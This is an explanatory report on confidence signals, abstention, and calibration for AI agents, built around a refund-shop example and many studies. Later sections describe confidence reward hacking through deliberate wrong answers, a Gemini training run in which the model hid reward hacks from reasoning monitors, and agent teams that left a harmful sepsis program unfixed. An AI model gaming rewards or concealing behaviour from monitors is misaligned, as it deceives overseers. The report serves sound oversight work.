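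Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Princeton found that models use their confidence when choosing whether to answer or abstain. They first measured GPT-4o's confidence in its answers when it had no option to abstain, using token probabilities corrected by temperature scaling, then offered that option on the same questions. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, but the shift from abstaining to answering was gradual, so this was not a strict cutoff.

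Researchers tested whether confidence causes abstention by changing the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between the model's average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model answered new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

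These results are compatible with the January study, because a model can have its own threshold without adjusting it to the stakes. Kumaran and colleagues also told the models what threshold to use, from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it followed the threshold only loosely. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. With the same prompt, Gemma hardly abstained until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 rewordings of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the main test used the rewording with the highest abstention rate.

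Moon's experiment shows how much the prompt's wording matters. It tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and stated the threshold in the prompt. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. A builder who tested only one threshold would see frequent abstention and might wrongly conclude that the model was applying the threshold.

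In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, and their choices still barely changed with the threshold. Their difficulty was therefore not just in estimating that probability. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to a stated probability. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about three points.

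Training models to follow thresholds has had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model should have answered more questions at a new threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, but it answered 17% at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 93%. Training on four thresholds made the model answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but with the added line it still answered almost every question.

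Terven and colleagues compared training a model to abstain with training a separate selector to accept or reject its answers, using Qwen3-14B and thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Rewarding the model for well-judged abstention gave no consistent improvement. On TriviaQA, the selector accepted 30.9% of answers with an error rate of 14.5%. A simpler filter, based on the original model's recalibrated assessment of each answer, accepted 20.2% with an error rate of 23.0%. On a different set of questions, the selector still beat that filter but did worse than never answering.

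Most of these models are small or outdated, and newer ones may follow instructed thresholds better. A builder can check this by giving the model the same cases at several thresholds and seeing whether it abstains more as the threshold rises. If code outside the model applies the threshold, raising it never leads to more accepted decisions, however the prompt is worded. The threshold is also easy to change. If the cost of an error falls from $500 to $50, the shop only has to change 0.99 to 0.90. The model can still abstain, and the software can treat an abstention as one more flag.

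## Using layered signals in agents that take many steps

An agent that handles a refund from start to finish makes many decisions. For the broken kettle, it might read the message, look up the order, search the policy, examine the photo, ask the carrier for a delivery record, calculate the amount, send the payment and write to the customer. With retries and follow-up questions, one request could take 20 steps. The whole sequence for one request is called a *run*.

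An error at one step becomes an input to the next, so a delivery date misread at step 3 can make every later step wrong. Some signals also become impractical or impossible to get. Lin and colleagues note that sampling takes more computation as the run gets longer, so five samples at each of 20 steps take about 100 generations. If the agent pays a customer during the run, repeating the whole run to see if it ends the same way may not be an option, because the second run could pay the customer again.

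### Where to put decision points

The most important check comes just before an action that the agent can't undo, such as sending a refund. Until the payment goes out, an employee can still correct a mistake made at any earlier step, so the signals at that point need to cover the whole case. A check that only compares the payment with the agent's own calculation will approve a refund based on a misread date.

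Unreliable tool results are another good place for a check. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that giving agents web search made them more overconfident, while a code interpreter made them less so. According to the paper, search results are noisy but can still raise an agent's confidence, whereas running code gives definite feedback. After a policy search, then, the shop should give little weight to the agent's stated confidence and check something else, such as the document's date.

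A tool result can also lower the confidence that the agent carries forward. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, suggests updating it at each step with

$$c_t = \delta\, c_t^{\text{raw}} + (1-\delta)\, c_{t-1}\,\gamma,$$

where $c_t^{\text{raw}}$ is the confidence computed from the current step alone, $\delta$ sets its weight, and $\gamma$ is the probability that the agent gave in advance to the kind of result the tool returned. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.4, the previous confidence was 0.9 and the current step scores 0.8. If the tool succeeds and the agent gave success a probability of 0.9, the new confidence is 0.81. If the tool returns an error to which the agent gave only 0.05, it is 0.35.

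This is a research plan, and Mao has no results yet for agents that use tools. The formula also changes the confidence only when a result is surprising. A search that returns last year's policy looks normal, so the confidence stays high.

Hand-overs need a check because the recipient often gets a conclusion without the doubts behind it. For example, an agent might conclude from a blurred photo that a customer qualifies for a refund. It should pass on the photo and its confidence along with the conclusion, especially if the recipient is another agent that might assume somebody has already checked.

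### How false flags add up

A signal that flags 5% of correct decisions may be tolerable when there is one decision per request. Over 20 steps, it produces one false flag per correct run on average. If the flags are independent between steps, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%.$$

The next table shows the results of applying the voting rules to runs in which every step is correct, assuming that the two signals' false flags are also independent of each other. In the last row, the shop uses two signals only before the payment and the message to the customer. At the other 18 steps, it uses checks that take little compute, such as schema tests, and each check flags 0.1% of correct steps.

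| Arrangement | False flags per correct run | Correct runs interrupted | Errors caught at a step with the signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal at every step | 1.00 | 64% | 80% |
| Two signals at every step, either can stop the run | 1.95 | 87% | 96% |
| Two signals at every step, both must agree | 0.05 | 5% | 64% |
| Two signals at two steps, either can stop the run, and cheap checks elsewhere | 0.21 | 20% | 96% |

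With one signal at every step, an employee would handle one false flag for every correct run. Reviewing every finished case once before payment would take about as much work and miss fewer errors. Requiring both signals to agree before flagging a step nearly eliminates false flags, but it misses 36% of errors at each step, including the payment step.

For most agents, the arrangement in the last row is the better starting point. It applies the strict rule where a mistake is permanent and weaker protection where the agent can still go back. The quick checks are still worth having, because catching a wrong order number at step 2 saves the agent 18 wasted steps.

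The independence assumption probably makes the figures for interrupted runs too high. An unusual but valid request may cause false flags at several steps of the same run, so the same number of false flags would fall on fewer runs. In the extreme case where a run gets a flag either at every step or at none, one signal would interrupt only 5% of correct runs, though the average would still be one flag per run.

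A builder can avoid assuming that an agent's steps are independent by setting the alarm threshold for whole runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) takes the highest suspicion score from each of a set of successful past runs and sets a threshold that few of those scores exceed. If new runs come from the same source, the false alarm rate holds for the whole run, regardless of its length or how its steps depend on each other. To be 95% sure that at most 5% of successful runs trigger an alarm, the builder needs at least 59 successful past runs. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest score in any of them.

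This procedure can use any suspicion score. Sadhuka and colleagues use a likelihood ratio, which compares how often the scores seen so far occur in failing runs and in successful ones. Across six datasets and three agents, the ratio controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than the raw or recalibrated scores did. On one dataset, stopping suspicious runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a threshold strict enough for a long run may still miss many errors.

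### When interrupting a run does harm

A false flag sent to an employee wastes a few minutes. If the software warns the agent or makes it redo a step, a false flag can turn a correct run into a wrong one. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Intervention Paradox* with a critic, a small model trained to predict whether a run would fail. The critic predicted failure very well on unseen tasks, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded a threshold, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning, at most three times per run.

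The table shows success rates without the critic and with the best of its four versions. The test used 100 HotpotQA questions and 202 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation.

| Agent | HotpotQA, alone | HotpotQA, with critic | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

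The critic helped a little on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, and never helped on HotpotQA. With MiniMax-M2.1, even the best version cost more than 25 percentage points. To explain the pattern, let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those that intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

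$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, so intervention would help only if more than 82% of runs failed. About 89% did.

The refund agent fails on 10% of requests. If warnings rescue 30% of those runs, they raise the success rate only if they cause fewer than 3.3% of the otherwise successful runs to fail. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot on 50 tasks, with and without intervention, before turning on a critic. The pilot may reveal serious harm like that seen with MiniMax-M2.1, but 50 refund requests would include only about five failures, too few to estimate $r$, the share of failing runs that warnings rescue.

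"Check at every decision point" is therefore too broad a rule. The better question is whether stopping at a given point improves the expected result by more than it costs. Lin and colleagues call this gain the *intervention advantage*:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{intervene}] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}],$$

where $U$ is the value of the final outcome and both averages take into account everything that has happened in the run so far. Chow's rule is the special case of a single decision with a fixed cost of review. In a long run, $A$ also depends on timing. Before the payment, a question to the customer may save the case. After it, the same question may achieve nothing.

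### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated run

Lin and colleagues use a simple example to show that multiplying the confidences of an agent's steps can give the wrong chance that the run succeeds, even when every step is perfectly calibrated. In the example, an agent takes two steps that must both succeed, and the same coin toss decides both. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for both, and the product is 0.25. But the run succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

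Multiplying the success rates of individual steps ignores the correlation between steps, just as multiplying two miss rates ignores the correlation between signals. In real agents this correlation tends to be positive, meaning that a run that has gone well so far is more likely to continue well. On ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues counted a step as right if it did not move the agent further from its goal, as measured by an expert planner. With Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no wrong steps, but 62% of runs had none. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

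Overconfident steps have the opposite effect. If an agent states 0.95 at each of four independent steps but is right only 80% of the time, the product is 0.81 and the true chance of success is 0.41. Lin and colleagues tested chains of four unrelated questions and found calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 for single steps and 0.36 to 0.53 for the products. Calibrating the steps first would remove much of this error, but the shop would still need to compare its estimates with the results of whole runs.

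### Measuring calibration during a run

For that comparison, Lin and colleagues propose the *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error* (TC-ECE). At chosen points in each run, called checkpoints, the system estimates the chance that the whole run will succeed. After the run ends, every estimate from it gets the label 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The TC-ECE is the ordinary ECE over the checkpoints of all runs together, so the shop needs to label only the final result of each run.

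Pooling early and late checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose an agent estimates a 0.7 probability of success at the first step of 100 runs, and 78 of them succeed. Forty runs reach step 10, where the agent again estimates 0.7, and 20 of those succeed. Successful runs account for 98 of the 140 checkpoints, or 70%, so the TC-ECE is 0, even though the agent's estimate is 8 points too low at the first step and 20 points too high at step 10.

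Lin and colleagues therefore also report the *signed gap* for each step, which is the average stated chance of success minus the share of runs that succeeded. In the example, it is −0.08 at step 1 and +0.20 at step 10.

### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions by searching for articles, with a limit of six steps per question. It succeeded on 65.7% of them and took 3.2 steps on average, which gave 954 checkpoints. The other main experiments used ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps per episode. Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes, averaging 33.5 steps, and succeeded in 51.4% of them. Llama-3.1-8B played 416 episodes, averaging 38.3 steps, and succeeded in 31.7%.

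Lin and colleagues asked the agents at every step to estimate the chance that the run would succeed. They compared these estimates with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

| Estimate | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B: TC-ECE | AUROC | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B: TC-ECE | AUROC | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B: TC-ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.293 |
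| The same, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.588 | 0.008 | 0.549 | under 0.001 | 0.498 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.630 | 0.193 | 0.732 | 0.093 | 0.662 |
| Step number only | 0.046 | 0.562 | 0.021 | 0.755 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, the agent's stated chance of success ranked runs slightly better than the step number but was less well calibrated, though neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. On ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better at both ranking and calibration. Successful ALFWorld episodes usually end early and failing ones continue towards the limit, so an episode still going at step 45 will probably fail. The refund agent may show a similar pattern, and steps are trivial to count, so any confidence signal should have to outperform the step number.

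The baseline should not use the final length of the run, which isn't known until the agent finishes. On HotpotQA, 77% of the three-step runs succeeded, but only 13% of those that reached the six-step limit did. Adding the final length raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645.

Recalibration with isotonic regression cut the HotpotQA calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 without improving the ranking. Llama was an extreme case because its stated confidence was higher in failing episodes than in successful ones, which put its AUROC below 0.5. Isotonic regression can't reverse a ranking, so it gave almost every checkpoint the same value, the overall success rate. This reduced the calibration error to nearly zero but made the signal useless for choosing which runs to stop.

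Calibration on HotpotQA also changed from step to step, despite the good pooled score. Before recalibration, the signed gap rose steadily from −0.17 at step 1 to +0.32 at step 6, so the agent was too cautious at first and far too confident later. Recalibration reduced the early gaps but left the late ones almost unchanged, because most of the checkpoints used to fit it came from early steps. On ALFWorld, the gap over the last ten steps was +0.42 for Qwen3.5-9B and +0.83 for Llama. A team with enough long runs could fit a separate correction for late steps or include the step number in a logistic regression.

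Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 71.7% of the same HotpotQA questions correctly, more than Qwen2.5-32B, but its TC-ECE was about twice as high, at 0.248, and it was overconfident at every step. Its stated confidence did rank runs better than the step number, which was no better than guessing for Gemini's short runs. The value of stated confidence therefore varies with both the model and the task, so builders have to measure it for their own agent.

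The ALFWorld episodes also show why a check just before the final action isn't enough. In episodes with a wrong step, the first one came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both agents stated an average confidence of about 0.85 in that action. In about 60% of these episodes, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but no more than 10% ended in success. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents spent undoing the error. Early errors may do less harm when an agent has a generous step limit. The long runs here also come from fairly small models in one simulated environment.

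### Judging a finished run by its token probabilities

A run contains more evidence than the agent's last statement of confidence. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, or HTC, which Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, introduced, uses the probabilities of the tokens that the agent wrote at every step. It turns them into 48 numbers, or features, in four groups:

| Group | Features | What they measure |
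|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | How confidence rises or falls, mostly between steps |
| Position | 14 | Confidence and its spread at the first and last steps |
| Stability | 10 | How even the token probabilities are within steps, and how much that varies across the run |
| Structure | 5 | The number of steps and the number of tokens in them |

A logistic regression then turns the features into a probability of success. With only a few hundred labelled runs, 48 weights could easily fit noise, so the training penalises large weights. One version keeps all the features, while the other, HTC-Reduced, sets many weights to exactly zero and keeps about 5 to 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark.

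Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on eight benchmarks: SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA for factual questions, MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) for difficult reasoning, and GAIA for tasks that need planning and tools. They used 500 runs per benchmark, except for GPQA (448) and GAIA (165). Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the results, and its grades matched those of human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample. The table shows three of the benchmarks.

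| Method | SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC | GPQA: ECE | AUROC | HLE: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token probability at the last step, temperature-scaled | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| HTC-Reduced | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

HTC had the best score in every column, and its gain in AUROC on GPQA is substantial. The drop in calibration error on HLE is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison was with temperature scaling, which can't push high scores below 0.5. HTC's Brier score on HLE suggests that the agent succeeded on only about a tenth of the questions, so temperature scaling could never match the success rate. Platt scaling would have been a fairer baseline. HTC's AUROC on HLE was only 0.016 above that of the last step's token probability.

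To see which features mattered, Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks. All 48 features together reached an AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.828 for the ten stability features alone and 0.783 for the five structure features alone. Part of this performance probably comes from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, since HTC-Reduced scored no higher than 0.816 on any single benchmark. Even so, a builder can get much of the benefit from step and token counts, which fits how well the step number did on ALFWorld.

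A trained version of HTC sometimes works on new tasks. One trained on SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA itself, with an ECE of 0.070 against 0.082. On GPQA, however, its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a version trained on GPQA. Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven benchmarks and applied it to GAIA. Its ECE was lower than that of a version trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but it ranked runs less well, with an AUROC of 0.647 against 0.686. The shop will probably need to label some of its own runs.

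HTC needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with models that return only text. It also scores a run only after the last step. If an agent only answers questions, the system can still withhold the answer at that point. The refund agent would already have sent the payment, unless the shop has it end the run with a proposed payment and sends the money only after HTC has scored the run. Zhang and colleagues suggest training versions of HTC for unfinished runs but have not yet fully developed them.

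### A commercial design that checks every tool call

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a system that scores six signals before each tool call and can block the call. Most of the signals concern security or habit rather than how likely the agent is to be right.

| Signal | What it checks | Does it concern confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial injection detection | Known phrases used to plant instructions for the agent | No |
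| Sensitive target detection | Passwords, keys and similar secrets in the call | No |
| Dangerous tool detection | Tools that match patterns of destructive operations | No |
| Behavioural consistency | Whether the call resembles the agent's past tool use | Indirectly, if unusual calls are more often wrong |
| Confidence calibration | Stated confidence against past accuracy | Yes |
| Reasoning quality | Whether the agent gave reasons before acting | Indirectly at most |

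A refund of £45 for a kettle that cost £29 could pass all six. The tool is the one the agent always uses, the call contains no secrets, and the agent may have given fluent reasons and stated the same confidence as usual. The shop would still need the order lookup to catch the error.

The structure around the signals is more useful to copy. AWS calls the six checks fast first-pass filters and does not rely on them alone. A gateway outside the agent's own software applies fixed rules to every call and refuses anything the rules don't explicitly allow. New agents can only read and list data, and they gain permissions as a score over their last 50 actions rises. Fifty actions give only a rough estimate of reliability, since an agent that gets 45 of them right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 79% to 96%.

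The AWS article explains how to build such a system but gives no figures for errors prevented, correct calls blocked or results without the extra layer, so it doesn't show that the design works. To find out, the shop could first record the six scores without acting on them and count how many wrong calls each one would have flagged. Blocking a call changes what the agent does next, so the shop would then need to turn blocking on for a random half of its requests and compare the share of correct refunds in the two halves.

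## Failures in service and how to detect them

A combination of signals that passes its tests can still fail in service, because the shop's policies, customers, models and employees change afterwards. The calculations below use two signals whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 and whose false flags are independent. Out of 10,000 decisions, the shop carries out the 8,242 that both signals pass, and 120 of those (about 1.5%) are wrong.

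### One fault that reaches every signal

Suppose the shop extends its return period from 14 days to 30, but the assistant's database keeps the old policy. About 200 of every 10,000 requests arrive between day 15 and day 30, and the assistant wrongly refuses them all. If the signals rely on the same document and treat these refusals like correct decisions, both signals pass about 180 of the 200. The number of errors carried out rises from 120 to 300, but the flag rates and the agreement between the signals do not change. A tampered document can have the same effect.

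After every policy change, the shop can check for this fault by sending the assistant a few test requests with known answers, such as a return on day 20. If the shop logs which version of each document a signal used, it can easily trace the cause. To prevent the fault, at least one signal needs its own access to the current policy.

Labelling mistakes can also distort both signals, and the final test won't reveal this because its labels contain the same mistakes. The shop can ask a second employee to relabel 200 of the cases without seeing the first labels, then correct the errors and refit the signals.

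A model update can shift several signals at once. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) examined instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and good answers, using two benchmarks that covered 29 and 42 languages. After tuning on data in widely used languages, models could become much more confident in languages with little training text, with little or no gain in accuracy. If a supplier made such an update, a confidence threshold of 0.9 would let through more errors in those languages. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards probabilities slightly below 1, kept models better calibrated across all the languages.

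The usual symptom of an update like this is a jump in the share of decisions above the threshold. To catch the problem earlier, the shop can stay on the old version while it tests the new one on past requests whose correct verdicts it already knows, which avoids extra labelling. Reusing the old model's 200 wrong decisions isn't enough, because the new model will make different mistakes.

### Groups that the average hides

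A score can be calibrated overall and still be far too high for one group, such as the disputed requests or customers who write in a particular language. Suppose 1,000 decisions each have a combined score of 0.95, 900 for customers who write in English and 100 for customers who write in Bengali. If 97% of the English decisions and 77% of the Bengali ones are right, then 95% are right overall and the score is calibrated, but the error rate for the Bengali group is 23% rather than the 5% the score implies.

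Matta and colleagues prove the general point with an extreme group, the outputs that are wrong. Accuracy in that group is zero, so the calibration error in each bin equals the average confidence there. The shop can't identify that group in advance, but it can check calibration separately for each language, topic and type of customer.

A confidence signal can also become miscalibrated when one group of requests grows as a share of the total. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Suppose a bad batch of kettles raises the share of disputed requests from 20% to 40%. At the accuracies used earlier (97% for simple requests and 62% for disputed ones), the assistant's overall accuracy falls from 90% to 83%. A signal that always reports 0.9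 is then 7 points too high, even though the model has not changed.

In some languages the signals may barely work. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports results for four models on exam questions in languages with little training text. The ECE ranged from 0.27 for Qwen2.5 to 0.39 for Mistral, and the AUROC from 0.51 for Phi to 0.62 for Mistral. Recalibration would improve only the ECE, so where the AUROC is 0.51 the shop would need to use a different signal or send the requests to an employee.

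A signal's usefulness can also change with the task. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which a small model answers first and a larger one takes over when confidence is low. They used three model families and asked every question in English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options. In the table, the AUROC measures how well low confidence picks out errors that the larger model corrects. The gain compares sending the least confident half of the questions to the larger model with sending a random half.

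| Task | AUROC | Gain in accuracy over random choice | Both models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 points | 11% to 12% |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 points | 21% to 28% |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 points | 64% to 67% |

On the knowledge and reasoning questions, low confidence was almost useless for choosing which questions to pass on. Even in the most confident fifth of their answers, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time. Testing the system only on topic classification would not have revealed this problem.

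A single confidence cutoff also gave languages unequal access to the larger model. With half of all questions passed on, the gap between the most and least favoured language ranged from 3 to 30 percentage points. English lost out most often, with an average of 44% of its questions passed on. Hossen and colleagues removed the gap by passing on the half of each language's questions with the lowest confidence. This made a statistically detectable difference to overall accuracy in only two of nine settings, and the change was less than 0.7 points in both. It did not consistently narrow the differences in accuracy between languages. The models had at most 4 billion parameters and the questions were multiple choice, so the effects may be larger or smaller in the shop.

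If the assistant makes more mistakes on refund requests in Bengali, the employee should see more of those requests, so equal shares are not necessarily the right goal. It is better to recalibrate each language separately, so that a score of 0.99 means the same thing for every customer. Platt scaling needs about 100 errors per language, or about 1,000 labelled decisions at an error rate of 10%. With fewer labels, the shop can fit one logistic regression to all the languages, with an extra term for each language that raises or lowers its scores.

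### Training against a signal

If training rewards a model for looking sure or consistent, the model can earn the reward without being right more often, and the signal no longer indicates whether its answers are correct.

The clearest case is training on majority votes, where the model answers each question several times and is rewarded for answers that match the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the probability of the initially most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose the assistant refuses a valid claim in 60% of runs and approves it in 40%. After enough of this training, it refuses every time, so its self-consistency has risen from 60% to 100% while its accuracy on that claim has fallen from 40% to zero.

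The same pattern appears in experiments. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics problems. Training on majority votes raised agreement among the model's samples much faster than training on the true answers, but the extra agreement didn't make the model more accurate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained several small models on majority votes and found that only those specialised in mathematics improved. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output. Rewarding a model's certainty about its own answers led to collapse in every setting tested. *ConsistRM* (2026) also found worse results when it rewarded token-level confidence, and attributes this to the model favouring overconfident, wrong tokens.

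Imperfect labels did much less harm. When Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the correct labels with wrong ones, most models did about as well on the tests. A shop training its assistant should therefore prefer an employee's somewhat unreliable verdicts to a reward for agreement.

Even a reward for good calibration can backfire. Suppose training gives a model $1 - (c-y)^2$ points, where $c$ is its stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a question where it has a 60% chance of being right, the best it can do honestly is to state 0.6, which earns 0.76 points on average. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0, it earns the full point. Tan, Lin and Motani (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They show that it can arise on practical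 datasets and give methods for building rewards that resist it. In this example, one extra point for a right answer is enough. With a chance $p$ of being right, the honest model then earns

$$p + 1 - p(1-p) = 1 + p^2,$$

which is 1.36 for $p = 0.6$, while the deliberate error still earns 1.

Training that rewards only correctness leaves confidence mostly unchanged. Yaldiz and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on content moderation, and its accuracy rose from 81.8% to 88.8%. Its ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.107, but almost entirely because it made fewer errors. It still gave nearly every decision a probability close to 1. When they changed the training to adjust the probability of the decision token directly, ECE fell by up to 9 points and accuracy stayed about the same.

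Google ran into a related problem with written reasoning, which people and software read for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for reward hacks visible in its reasoning. Reward hacks are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. The share of them that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

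Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. If the first figure means that 100 hacks became 126, the number mentioned in its reasoning fell from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The run was small and not part of any production model, but in a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

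The shop could make the same mistake accidentally. If it trains the assistant on past decisions that both signals passed, the training data will include the 120 confident errors and leave out the cases that an employee corrected. Rewriting the prompt until fewer decisions get flagged has a similar effect, even without training. The warning sign is that the flag rate falls but the error rate found in audits does not fall correspondingly. To prevent this, the shop should train on verdicts that an employee has checked and keep at least one signal out of all training and prompt selection.

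*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) shows that hostile input can also shift a model's stated confidence. Large payments should therefore also depend on something the customer's message can't change, such as the order record.

### Checks that rely on each other

Adding checks can make each one less thorough. For example, a developer might instruct the judge model to ignore the refund amount because the order lookup checks it. If the lookup later stops covering orders paid with gift cards, neither check verifies the amount on those orders, even though both still run.

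A similar problem arises in teams of AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. The main task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, one agent managed the project and assigned each of the other eight a part of the program. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% of cases among the test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

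Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Anthropic models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

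To find the cause, another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. The first column of figures in the table gives the estimated gain over the ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, across the five models. The second gives the gain that remains after accounting for those three behaviours.

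| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 12 points |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Srinivasan and colleagues call the cause diffusion of responsibility, because agents in teams kept to their own parts and more often ignored a problem or left it to others. The safety lead was an agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The written specification worked differently, apparently by making the agents more cautious in their own parts. Using the safety lead and the specification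 together was the most reliable remedy.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The group chat helped some models, but its average gain was not statistically significant.

The explanation is less certain than the gap. The researchers did not randomly assign agents to test or fix the program, and the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models came from one company, and the tasks involved a trade-off, not detecting factual errors.

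Even so, the remedy is easy to apply in the shop. One person should be responsible for the share of wrong refunds that the shop carries out, and should have authority to change any check or stop payments. That person can look for gaps by putting a wrong refund into a test copy of the system and seeing which check stops it. The refund may pass every check even if each one works as its builder intended.

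### People who trust a pass or tire of flags

Employees and customers may also rely on the signals too much. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that about 15% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong across the languages tested (11% in English and 18% in Mandarin), and that people relied too much on such answers. A label such as "passed two independent checks" could make people trust the answers even more. In the running example, 1.5% of the decisions with that label are wrong, three times the 0.5% expected if the checks were independent.

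A safer label would show the error rate that audits found for similar decisions. An employee reviewing a flagged case should also decide on it before seeing the assistant's reasons or any signal that passed the case.

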